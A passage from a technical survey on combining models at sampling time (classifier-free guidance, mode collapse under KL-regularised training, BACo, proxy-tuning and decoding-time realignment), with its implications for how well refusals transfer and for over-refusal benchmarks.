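Both samplers lose more variety than the formula implies, and DDIM loses exponentially more. In a second counterexample, the unconditional distribution has two well-separated peaks and the prompt selects one of them. The product is almost identical to the conditional distribution, yet both samplers shift the samples' average, and the DDIM samples are also lopsided. The two peaks blur together at high noise levels, where guidance pushes samples away from the unwanted peak more strongly than the clean distributions would imply.

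Guidance doesn't sample the product. Bradley and Nakkiran show that, for very small steps, each guided DDPM step instead combines a predictor and a corrector. The predictor removes some noise with DDIM, using only the conditional model. The corrector then makes one move of Langevin dynamics, a random walk that would settle into a chosen distribution if it ran long enough. Here, that distribution is the product at the current noise level, with the weight $\gamma' = 2\gamma - 1$. The proof adds half a unit of the conditional score from the predictor to half a unit of the guided score for $\gamma'$ from the corrector, which gives the conditional score a total weight of $(1+\gamma')/2 = \gamma$. With a guidance weight of 3, the corrector's target distribution is the product for a weight of 5, but the corrector makes only one small move before the noise level changes.

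### Two peaks at −3 and 3

A formula for the guided distribution itself was available only for single normal distributions, which have one peak and so can't lose any. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a case with several peaks. They model the images for a prompt as a mixture of $K$ normal distributions with shares $\pi_k$, centres $\mu_k$ and a common covariance $\Sigma$. The unconditional model is a single normal distribution with centre $\bar\mu$ and the same covariance, and all the $\mu_k$ are equally far from $\bar\mu$. They chose the simpler distribution for the unconditional model, even though it should contain every image, because unconditional models are in practice much cruder than conditional ones.

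For the deterministic sampler, the guided distribution is

$$p_\gamma(x \mid c) = W_\gamma(x)\,\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\big(x;\ \bar\mu + \gamma(\mu_k - \bar\mu),\ \gamma\Sigma\big)$$

The sum is the original mixture with every centre moved $\gamma$ times as far from $\bar\mu$ and every covariance multiplied by $\gamma$. This magnifies what distinguishes each group of images. The sampler would produce exactly this enlarged mixture if its starting noise had variance $\gamma$. But it starts from ordinary noise, which is too concentrated around zero, and the factor $W_\gamma$ accounts for the difference. $W_\gamma$ is largest at the image the sampler produces from a starting noise of exactly zero and falls towards zero far from that image, so samples concentrate around it.

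In one dimension everything can be computed. Let the conditional distribution have two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and let the unconditional one be a standard normal distribution. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $F_\gamma(x)$ for the share of the enlarged mixture that lies below $x$,

$$W_\gamma(x) = \sqrt{\gamma}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{\gamma-1}{2}\,\big[\Phi^{-1}(F_\gamma(x))\big]^2\Big)$$

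At $\gamma = 3$, the enlarged mixture has peaks at −9 and 9, each with variance 3. One standard deviation inside the right-hand peak, at 7.27, about 58% of the mixture lies below $x$, and $W$ is 1.66. One standard deviation outside it, at 10.73, 92% lies below $x$, and $W$ is 0.24. The two points had equal density before the correction, but the inner one is now about seven times as likely. Starting noise of zero leads to $x = 0$, where $W$ is largest, but the enlarged mixture has almost no probability there. The correction therefore shifts samples towards zero within each peak, and half of the samples remain in each.

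The product that guidance was supposed to sample has peaks at $\pm 3\gamma$, each with variance 1. The table compares it with the guided samples. In the last two rows, the left-hand peak holds 40% of the conditional distribution instead of half.

| | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 3$ | $\gamma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: median of the right-hand peak | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| Guidance: median of the right-hand peak | 3 | 8.1 | 27.0 |
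| Product: width of the middle half of that peak | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Guidance: width of the middle half of that peak | 1.35 | 1.80 | 2.63 |
| Product: share of a 40% peak | 40% | 23% | 1.7% |
| Guidance: share of a 40% peak | 40% | 33% | 21% |

Guidance keeps more variety than the product in this example, within each peak and between the two, whereas in Bradley and Nakkiran's example it kept less. So there is no general rule that sampling step by step makes collapse worse. (The share of the smaller peak is $0.4^\gamma/(0.4^\gamma + 0.6^\gamma)$ under the product and $\Phi(\sqrt{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.4))$ under guidance.)

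Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that, however large $\gamma$ becomes, $W_\gamma$ is never narrower than a normal curve with the covariance $\Sigma$ of a single peak, so the samples can't all collapse onto one image. This bound doesn't preserve the share of smaller peaks. In the example with unequal peaks, the smaller one's share still goes to zero as $\gamma$ grows, though much more slowly than under the product.

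They tested the predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and image models they had trained on ImageNet. Stronger guidance pushed samples along the predicted directions and had no net effect along random ones. They also chose prompts for which FLUX, without extra guidance, produced two kinds of image about equally often, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance increased, more of the samples were of the same kind as the image generated from near-zero noise, but some of the other kind remained even at high guidance weights. Starting from exactly zero noise sometimes produced badly distorted images, so they removed only the coarse structure of the noise.

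### Three stages of sampling

The order of events during sampling explains how a smaller peak loses its share. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, divide sampling into three stages, again using a mixture of normal distributions to model the output with the prompt and a single normal distribution to model the output without it.

1. **Direction shift.** At high noise the peaks are invisible, and the score reflects only their weighted average. Guidance pulls every sample faster towards a point $\gamma$ times as far out as that average, which lies on the side of the larger peak.
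2. **Mode separation.** As the noise falls, each sample moves towards one peak. For two peaks, Jin and colleagues prove that a region leading to the smaller one survives at any guidance weight. Guidance doesn't remove this region, but by now the first stage has carried most samples out of reach of it.
3. **Concentration.** Near a peak, guidance strengthens the pull towards its centre, so two samples that start close together end up even closer than they would without guidance.

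Their experiments with large image models fit this account. Strong guidance reduced variety in the overall image when applied early in sampling, and in fine details when applied late. Varying the guidance weight during sampling improved both quality and variety.

### What carries over to language models

In a language model, the same formula adds $\gamma$ times the aligned model's logits to $(1-\gamma)$ times its base model's logits. Because the program rescales the probabilities at every token, the result differs from the weighted product of the two models' distributions over complete outputs. Guided image generation has a similar discrepancy.

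The weakening of minorities also carries over to language models, and it is stronger within a single token because the next-token distribution is exactly the product, which a diffusion sampler only approximates. Suppose two words are equally good, and the base model gives them equal probability while the aligned model gives them 60% and 40%. At a weight of 3, the less likely word's probability is 23%, and at a weight of 10 it is 1.7%, the same as the product's figures in the table. The bound on collapse does not prevent this, because it depends on the shape of the starting noise.

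Magnification has no direct counterpart in text. A generated image can have more contrast than any image in the training data, but a language model can only output tokens from its vocabulary, so extrapolating logits changes how often a word appears, not the word itself. Text also has no zero-noise sample that attracts the others, because a language model draws fresh randomness at every token. The nearest equivalent, the greedy output, comes from a different procedure.

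The analogy between the three stages and text generation is looser. The first words of a reply often settle its subject and form, as the early steps settle an image's layout. If the analogy holds, a system such as ALIGNBEAM, which mixes only the first few tokens, applies the expert where it reduces variety the most on harmless requests. However, Jin and colleagues studied only images, and their theorems depend on noise levels that text does not have.

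### Safe replies can keep their variety

Does safety have to cost variety at all? In principle it doesn't. Let $S$ be the set of safe replies to a prompt and $P(S)$ the probability that the base model writes one. Now condition the base model on safety, which means removing every unsafe reply and rescaling the rest:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(y) = \begin{cases} P(y)/P(S) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

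Filtering out unsafe replies divides the probability of every safe reply by the same number, so a reply that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the resulting distribution the filtered model and studies it for tasks where a program marks each answer as right or wrong. In the paper's example, five possible outputs have probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are valid. Filtering raises the probabilities of those three to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

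The filtered model is also the smallest possible change to the base model. For any distribution $Q$ that produces only safe replies,

$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\text{safe}}) + \log\frac{1}{P(S)}$$

and the first term on the right is zero only if $Q$ is the filtered model. For a base model with a risk of 10%, as in the earlier running example, the unavoidable change is $\log(1/0.9) = 0.105$.

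If a perfect judge of safety existed, sampling from this target would need no second language model. A program could draw replies from the base model until the judge approved one. If 10% of the base model's replies are unsafe, this takes 1.1 tries on average, but on a prompt where only one reply in 1,000 is safe, it takes an average of 1,000. The resulting replies would be as safe and varied as possible, but no more helpful than the base model's, because filtering keeps all the harmless failures, such as replies that ignore the question or repeat themselves.

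Any safety expert can also be tested against the filtered model. In the log-ratio form, the expert multiplies each reply's base probability by $e^{r(y)}$, so the relative probabilities of safe replies stay the same only if $r$ has the same value for all of them. Any difference in $r$ between two safe replies is a preference unrelated to safety. For instance, suppose the base model phrases a refusal one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time. If the expert's factor is 4 for the first and 1 for the second, the combined model uses the first 86% of the time. Chat models learn many such preferences about tone and layout, so using an ordinary chat model as the expert narrows the output more than safety requires, and a larger mixing weight increases the excess.

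### Why KL-regularised training collapses anyway

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference during training, so one might expect it to preserve variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that it "prevents mode collapse", since the best model under the penalty gives every output a probability above zero. That is correct but very weak, as one can see from the ratio of two replies' probabilities under the optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from this ratio:

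$$\log\frac{P^*(y_1)}{P^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two replies adds 100 to the log of their probability ratio. If the two replies were equally likely under the reference model, the better-scoring one is now about $10^{43}$ times as likely. The other still has a nonzero probability, but it will never be sampled in practice. Even a perfect optimiser would produce this collapse, because the collapsed distribution maximises the objective.

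Equal rewards cause a different problem. The last term vanishes, and the two replies keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another, it remains 15 times as likely. Dymetman treats this property as the ideal, since it retains as much of the base model as possible. GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be likely, so they treat it as a failure. Both describe the same distribution but disagree about what variety means. I think safety doesn't require choosing between the two definitions, since either is compatible with a risk of zero.

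Their remedy picks one good answer $z$ as an anchor and replaces the reward of every other answer $y$ above a quality threshold with $r(z) + \beta\,(\log P_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y))$. Multiplying $P_{\text{ref}}(y)$ by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ then gives the same number for every such $y$, so all good answers become equally likely. The change improved variety and quality in tests on language models and on models that generate molecules. If the threshold tested only for safety, the method would make harmless nonsense as likely as a good answer, so it also needs a measure of quality.

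With a reward of 1 for safe replies and 0 for unsafe ones, the optimum does not collapse in this way. It approaches the filtered model as $\beta$ shrinks, and $\beta$ need not be very small. Dymetman's formulas imply that a $\beta$ of about 0.21 is enough to raise a base model from 90% safe to 99.9% safe. In practice, models trained with right-or-wrong rewards still lose variety, which Dymetman attributes to the limits of the networks. There may be no setting of the weights that reproduces the filtered model exactly, in which case training can only produce one of many approximations to it.

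A small $\beta$ makes that choice a bad one. In the example with five outputs, one candidate is valid 93% of the time and otherwise closely resembles the filtered model. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, the objective ranks the repetitive candidate higher, because the gain of five percentage points in validity outweighs the loss of variety. A network can also memorise one valid answer more easily than it can spread probability correctly over all of them, which requires coordination at every token.

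Dymetman demonstrates this with texts of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A text is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible texts, and the base model generates a valid one 35% of the time. The trained model has no access to the first token when it generates the last, so it cannot represent the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the three texts that repeat a single token. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on just one text. The training algorithm can also contribute to the collapse, since even a model that could represent the target collapsed at small $\beta$ when trained with ordinary gradient steps.

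*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes training towards the filtered model with a different measure of distance. Ordinary training minimises $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P^*)$, which penalises bad outputs more than missing good ones. The reverse, $\text{KL}(P^*\,\|\,Q)$, penalises missing good outputs more, and so preserves variety. The paper uses a family of measures that runs from one to the other, so that developers can choose the balance. In Dymetman's small experiment, only 39% of outputs were valid from the model that minimised the variety-preserving measure, barely better than the base model. So few valid outputs may be tolerable in mathematics, where a program can check several attempts, but hardly in a safety expert.

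*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. All these accounts matter for sampling-time combination because the safety expert has usually had such training, and the log-ratio passes the expert's preferences, including any collapse, on to the combined model.

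### Base-Aligned Model Collaboration

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much variety alignment training removes. They took open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and drew ten replies to each. A classifier grouped equivalent replies, and a reward model scored their quality. The base model Llama-3-8B averaged 8.13 distinct replies out of ten and a reward of 1.28, while its aligned version averaged 2.58 distinct replies and a reward of 7.62.

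BACo switches between a base model and an aligned model while writing, to get both variety and quality. The simplest rules depend on how certain the base model is. The base model writes the next word if its top probability is below a threshold, or if its entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) is above a threshold. Otherwise the aligned model does. Other rules depend on the content and assign punctuation and formatting, or function words such as "and", to the aligned model. The best-performing method combined two rules, assigning punctuation and formatting to the aligned model and then applying the probability threshold to everything else.

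Three further rules keep the text coherent. The aligned model always writes the first token, the models switch only at the ends of words, and a reply may end only where ending is the aligned model's most likely next step. Some replies still stopped too early when the threshold strongly favoured the base model.

The comparison covered WildChat dialogues, long stories, and short creative and open-ended requests from NoveltyBench. It used 11 measures of variety and two of quality. The competing methods were each model alone at various temperatures (a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities), prompts that ask for different answers, diverse beam search, two kinds of ensemble, and Nudging. Coverage in the table is the area under a method's curve of variety against quality, and ranges from 0 to 1. The last column is the share of the best available trade-offs between variety and quality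 that each method supplied.

| Method | Coverage | Share of best trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.098 | 14.3% |
| Aligned model alone | 0.186 | 39.0% |
| Nudging | 0.261 | 9.6% |
| Best prompting method | – | 2.4% |
| Best ensemble | – | 1.5% |
| BACo, best version | 0.403 | 32.7% |

Wang, Yang and colleagues report a 21.3% joint improvement in variety and quality for BACo over the strongest competitors. The aligned model alone supplied more of the best trade-offs than BACo overall, which they attribute to high temperatures producing long, poor text with many different words. On measures of meaning, BACo supplied 40.5% of the best trade-offs and the aligned model 29.2%. BACo's advantage was less clear with OLMo 2 on NoveltyBench, where Nudging had higher coverage (0.281 against 0.236).

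An ensemble that merged the two models' next-token probabilities before sampling produced none of the best trade-offs on NoveltyBench. Random switching reached a coverage of 0.451 there, close to the best router's 0.474, though mostly by varying the wording. The gap between the ensemble and random switching is surprising because choosing a model at random for each token is equivalent to averaging their probabilities. It probably comes from BACo's extra rules and from testing random switching at many settings. Switching between two aligned models gave a coverage of only 0.014, so the variety seems to come from the base model.

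Four annotators with a background in computer science also compared BACo with the aligned model, using 20 prompts from each of two datasets and three replies per method.

| | NoveltyBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the aligned model, from 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Quality of BACo, from 1 to 5 | 4.04 | 3.83 |
| Prompts where BACo was more varied | 79.0% | 63.9% |
| Prompts where BACo had the most creative reply | 79.6% | 61.8% |

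The quality scores don't show that BACo writes better than an aligned model in normal use. To compare variety fairly, Wang, Yang and colleagues adjusted both systems until their automatic quality scores were nearly equal. In a published example, the aligned model ran at a temperature of 1.45, and two of its three replies turned into gibberish.

BACo's experiments measure variety and quality but not safety, as they include no harmful requests, refusal rates or attacks. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that greater variety "might amplify harmful generations if safeguards are not in place" and recommend ordinary content filters. When the base model is uncertain, Nudging uses the aligned model, while BACo's probability rule uses the base model. Fei and colleagues found that most of the changes from alignment training occur at these uncertain positions, so BACo may remove some of the effects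 of safety training along with the repetitiveness. Measuring how much would require a test on harmful requests.

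## Transfer experiments: adding a small model's fine-tuning to a large base model

The best test of the transfer assumption compares the combination (a large base model plus a small pair's log-ratio) with two models: the small fine-tuned model and a large model fine-tuned with the same recipe. To be useful, the combination has to beat the small fine-tuned model, which takes much less compute to run, and should come close to the large fine-tuned model. Some experiments lack the large fine-tuned model, so they can show an improvement but not how much of the effect of fine-tuning carried over.

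### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model has learned to answer with a place but lacks the information to name the right one. The large base model has that information but may continue with his year of birth instead. The log-ratio between the small chat model and its base model favours places over years, and the large base model's probabilities favour the correct place.

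The 2023 experiments used three model families. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large base models had 65 billion (Llama), 70 billion (Llama 2) and 180 billion (Falcon). Each system answered 256 prompts from a collection of everyday chatbot conversations and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The experiments used GPT-4 to check the responses for factual errors and estimate the probability that a critical user would be satisfied.

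Mitchell and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the small fine-tuned model had 0 and the large one had 1. Averaged over model families and datasets, the large base model with the small pair's log-ratio reached nearly 0.7 on factuality and gained less on helpfulness. The reverse, adding a large pair's log-ratio to a small base model, improved helpfulness more than factuality. Factuality therefore seems to depend mainly on the size of the base model, and helpfulness mainly on the size of the fine-tuned one. Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests through fine-tuning, so if refusal follows the same pattern as helpfulness, using a small fine-tuned model will limit how well the combined system refuses.

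GPT-4's judgments were noisy. On 100 replies, it agreed with human annotators about whether a reply contained an error only 61% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Mitchell and colleagues then carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them. GPT-4 was therefore more accurate than the annotators, but averages over many replies are more reliable than any single judgment.

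At most positions, the combination's next-token probabilities were close to those of the small chat model alone. They differed sharply at a few, such as where the response gave the number of calories in a cup of cauliflower. On these prompts, then, the small chat model determined most of the wording, and the large base model mainly corrected details. If the same holds for harmful requests, the combination will refuse roughly what the small model refuses. The similarity also made sampling about 2.5 times faster without changing the output, because the small chat model could propose several tokens at a time for the other models to check all at once.

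One experiment did measure harm. Mitchell and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 2 7B on people's preferences, one for helpfulness only and one for harmlessness only, and mixed their log-ratios:

$$r(y) = \lambda\,r_{\text{help}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{safe}}(y)$$

Changing $\lambda$ moved the system smoothly between more helpful and less harmful replies, with no further training. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with the 70-billion one made the system more helpful at the same rate of harmful replies. The experiment did not include a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same preferences, so it can't show how close the combination came to matching direct fine-tuning.

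The 2024 proxy-tuning study by Liu, Han and colleagues compared the combination with a fully trained large model, using Meta's own chat models. With a 7-billion-parameter pair, the combination closed 88% of the gap between the Llama 2 70B base model and its chat version, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. On prompts made of hateful statements, the large base model produced toxic text about two-thirds of the time, while the combination and the small chat model alone almost never did. This toxicity result shows that the small model's behavior persists when it is combined with a base model ten times its size, but the test was too easy to reveal any difference between the combination and the fully trained model.

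The proxy-tuned model gave truthful open-ended answers more often than the directly tuned chat model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage some of its knowledge, while combining models at sampling time preserves it.

### A one-billion-parameter pair from another family

Those experiments took the small pair and the large base model from the same family. Hayase and colleagues converted from tokens to bytes, which let them add the log-ratio of a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to a base model from another family, Llama 3.1 8B.

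| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, base | OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuned | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

The maths result is more impressive. The prompt included five worked examples, so the base model already had a format to follow, and the combination still beat both of its parts by more than 20 percentage points. The knowledge test gave no examples. The base model scored 27.8% on it, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because it failed to produce a usable answer rather than because it knew almost nothing. Much of the gain on this test may come from the expert answering in the expected form.

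On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's replies to instructions with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from the base model's 0.9% to about the small expert's 33.5%. The gains are large, but Hayase and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the results don't show what share of the gains from real fine-tuning the method achieves.

### Reasoning habits

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers teaches models to pause, verify a step and redo it if it is wrong. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this behavior transfers between models that read both images and text, using the log-ratio form with a weight of 0.5. In the main experiments, the large "base" models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL that already followed instructions, so the experiments tested adding one more stage of training rather than replacing all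 of it.

One of the experts, VL-Rethinker, comes in 7, 32 and 72 billion parameter versions, which allows a direct comparison between the combination and a fully trained model. The last column of the table shows the combination's gain divided by the fully trained model's gain.

| Maths test | Size of large model | Without expert | With 7B expert | Fully trained | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
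| MathVista | 32B | 74.7% | 78.1% | 78.8% | 83% |
| MathVerse | 32B | 53.8% | 55.1% | 56.9% | 42% |
| MathVision | 32B | 38.4% | 39.2% | 40.5% | 38% |
| MathVista | 72B | 74.8% | 78.1% | 80.3% | 60% |
| MathVerse | 72B | 55.1% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 53% |
| MathVision | 72B | 38.1% | 39.5% | 43.9% | 24% |

Most of these shares are well below proxy-tuning's 88%. This may be partly because the large models already followed instructions, so they already had a gain that a small expert can easily supply. On a fourth reasoning test, the 32-billion-parameter combination beat the fully trained model, 52.5% to 50.8%.

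A small expert can help a large model with problems the expert mostly fails to solve. OpenVLThinker-7B scored 25.3% on MathVision, barely above the 25.1% of the model it was fine-tuned from, yet adding its log-ratio raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 38.4% to 40.8%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this gain can't come from the expert's knowledge. They say the expert makes words such as "Wait" and "However" more likely after a doubtful step, and the large model then finds the error using its own ability. But adding the same log-ratio lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 38.1% to 36.2%. With about 3,000 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so neither change is very certain.

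None of the experts clearly improved scores on MMMU, a test that depends heavily on subject knowledge, and neither did full reinforcement training.

An expert's own score does not predict how well it will steer another model, either. Xiao and colleagues trained two experts with two billion parameters each to answer questions about counting, depth and position in images, one on example answers and the other by reinforcement learning. Alone, they scored 61.0% and 58.4%, respectively. A larger model scored 62.7% alone, 62.5% with the expert trained on examples, and 66.3% with the expert trained by reinforcement learning. If safety experts behave the same way, choosing the small model with the best refusal scores could be a mistake.

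Xiao and colleagues varied the mixing weight from 0.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model, using two experts and two maths tests. Weights up to 1.0 generally helped. At its best weights, the VL-Rethinker expert brought the large model to 40.3% on MathVision and 57.2% on MathVerse, about level with full training. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best weights using the test questions themselves.

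As the weight approached 1.5, accuracy fell towards that of the small expert. Xiao and colleagues treat the small expert as the limit as the weight goes to infinity, but in that limit the formula picks the token with the highest log-ratio, however unlikely that token is.

The combination also shows some of the loss of variety that reinforcement learning causes. With one attempt per problem, it solved more problems than the 32-billion-parameter model did either with or without reinforcement learning. With many attempts, the 32-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning solved the most, the one with it solved the fewest, and the combination fell in between.

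### Subtracting knowledge

A log-ratio can also suppress what a large model knows, which is relevant to safety because some knowledge is dangerous. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, wanted this for finance. A model that remembers how share prices moved can't give a fair test of an investment strategy on past data. Their method, Divergence Decoding, fine-tunes one small model on the information to forget and another on information to retain, and then corrects the large model's logits in one of two ways. The linear correction is the usual log-ratio form, with the "forget" model as the anti-expert. The rank-based correction bans tokens outright:

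$$z_{\text{new}}(v) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } v \text{ is among the } k \text{ tokens with the largest } z^-(v) - z^+(v) \\ z(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Merchant and Levy found 41 company takeovers that Gemma 3 27B recalled in at least three of four tries and Gemma 3 4B in at most one. They split these into a set to try to remove and a set to keep, then asked the large model which companies a given buyer might acquire the following year. Both corrections made it name the targeted takeovers significantly less often.

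The rank-based correction with $k = 250$ lowered the large model's MMLU score from 77.9% to 75.1%, while the linear correction with a weight of 2 lowered it only to 77.6%. Judging from the formula, this is probably because the rank-based rule bans 250 tokens at every step, even when the two small models hardly differ and the linear correction is close to zero. On a general benchmark for removing knowledge, however, the rank-based correction was better at preventing word-for-word copying, and the linear correction was better at preventing correct answers about the content.

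The experiment worked because Merchant and Levy had a list of what to remove and could train the "forget" model on it. They excluded takeovers that the small model already knew, since fine-tuning on those would have changed its logits less. But no complete list of dangerous knowledge exists, and there is no reason to expect the log-ratio to suppress facts that neither small model has learned.

The method is also sensitive to format. Suppose the large model writes "1." and is about to name a company, while the small models assign higher probability to a ticker symbol or a bullet point. The log-ratio at that token then reflects layout rather than takeovers. If only one of the small models assigns high probability to the large model's format, the difference between them can make the output unstable. Merchant and Levy reduced the problem by training the small models on answers that the large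 model had written.

### Comparing mixtures with retrained models

All these experiments make two approximations, because they borrow the log-ratio from a small model and rescale at every token. Decoding-time realignment makes only the second, since it mixes an aligned model with its own reference model. One can then compare a mixture at weight $\lambda$ with a model retrained with the KL penalty divided by $\lambda$.

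Liu and colleagues compared mixtures with retrained models in 2024. They started with a toy task that rewarded a small summarisation model for producing summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced summaries with similar distributions of length. The researchers then ran a more realistic test on summaries of Reddit posts, with mixing weights from 0.5 to 10. They used the language model PaLM 2 to compare summaries of 1,000 posts, and the mixtures' win rates stayed close to those of the retrained models even at high weights.

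The match was worse on a measure that uses the models' probabilities directly. Liu and colleagues took pairs of summaries that people had ranked and checked how often each model gave the preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. Mixtures and retrained models agreed closely when $\lambda$ was low, but the gap grew as $\lambda$ increased. A judge can therefore rate two models as equally good even though their distributions differ.

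With very high weights, the text itself breaks down. Liu and colleagues asked mixtures of two versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card:

- At $\lambda = 0$, the reply gave instructions.
- At $\lambda = 1/6$, it condemned criminal activity and then offered a general overview of how to do it.
- At $\lambda = 1$, it advised strongly against the idea.
- At $\lambda = 10$, it still warned the user, but words ran together and the sentences lost coherence.

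This is only one prompt, but the reply at $\lambda = 1/6$ shows that a weight that is too low can add the tone of a refusal without removing the harmful content. A test that checks only for disapproving phrases would count that reply as safe.

Mixtures can also help developers choose the penalty for real training. For Zephyr-7B, a sweep suggested that $\lambda = 0.5$ would preserve nearly all of the model's quality in conversation. Liu and colleagues retrained the model with the corresponding penalty, which was twice the original. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.37 for the original, and its accuracy on school maths was 30.0%, up from the original's 12.7%.

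Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, extended the method to images. At each denoising step, the reference model and the aligned model each predict a normal distribution for the slightly cleaner image. If the two distributions have the same variance, their weighted product has that variance too, and its mean is $(1-\lambda)\mu_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\mu_{\text{aligned}}$. Manujith and colleagues trained the image model SDXL with six penalties from 500 to 10,000, and used each version to imitate the others. They did the same with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the average error in three automatic scores, as a percentage of the mean score.

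| Score | SDXL, λ up to 1 | SDXL, λ above 1 | SD 1.5, λ up to 1 | SD 1.5, λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (human preference) | 0.15% | 2.13% | 0.33% | 1.04% |
| HPS v2 (human preference) | 0.26% | 1.39% | 0.43% | 0.86% |
| CLIP (match with the prompt) | 0.43% | 1.34% | 0.45% | 2.07% |

The errors are small, but so are the differences between the retrained models. The standard deviation of their average PickScores is only 0.6% of the mean, and the SDXL error above $\lambda = 1$ is more than three times that. Below 1, the test is not very demanding. Mixtures that use the version trained with a penalty of 2,000 to imitate those trained with 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 miss the true PickScores by about 0.0002 on average. Assuming that all three score the same as the starting model would give an average error of about 0.0003.

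Manujith and colleagues warn that the variance of the product may be invalid when the weight $\lambda$ is above 1. An invalid variance can't explain the errors when both models have the same variance, as in their basic setup, because the weight then doesn't affect it. The mean is a more likely cause, because for $\lambda > 1$ it lies beyond both models' predictions, where neither model's training gives much assurance that the image will look right.

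Comparing whole sets of images gave less favourable results than the scores did. Manujith and colleagues took SDXL versions whose weak penalties had led to garish, over-optimised images, and mixed each with the reference model to imitate a version that was not over-optimised. They measured the distance between sets of images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower for more similar sets. Mixing reduced the distance from 73.0 to 50.7 for the worst version, but only from 50.0 to 48.4 for a mildly over-optimised one. Some distance would remain even between two sets from the same model, since each set had only about 1,000 images. Still, they acknowledge that a mixture's images may look different from the retrained model's even when the scores nearly match.

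### From helpfulness and reasoning to safety

In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the small model only has to recognise that the question asks for a place, and doesn't need to know the answer. A safety expert's task is often harder, as in the earlier example of a dangerous chemical named by an obscure synonym. Good transfer of answer formats or factual accuracy is therefore weak evidence that refusals will transfer on difficult requests.

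The reasoning experiments offer a more hopeful possibility. If a weak maths expert can prompt a large model to check its work, a weak safety expert might prompt it to consider the consequences of a request, and the large model could then use its own knowledge to decide how to respond. But the large models in those experiments had already learned to follow instructions. A base model that writes "Wait, this could be dangerous" may well give the dangerous instructions anyway, since plenty of text on the internet gives a warning and then the instructions.

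Average scores also hide the failures that matter most for safety. Closing 88% of a gap is an excellent result for helpfulness, but may not be for safety. If a base model complies with 90% of harmful requests and full alignment training would reduce this to 1%, a combination that closes 88% of that gap still complies with about 12%. Small test sets make such failures hard to rule out. A system that gave no harmful reply to 256 prompts could still have a true failure rate of more than 1%.

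## Safety benchmarks: refusals gained and harmless requests refused

A safety benchmark is a list of requests with a rule for scoring the replies. Two widely used ones, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on both, so researchers also test for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that look harmful. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a player who asks how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The XSTest benchmark contains 250 harmless requests of this kind and 200 similar requests that are unsafe.

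### Safety in the first few tokens

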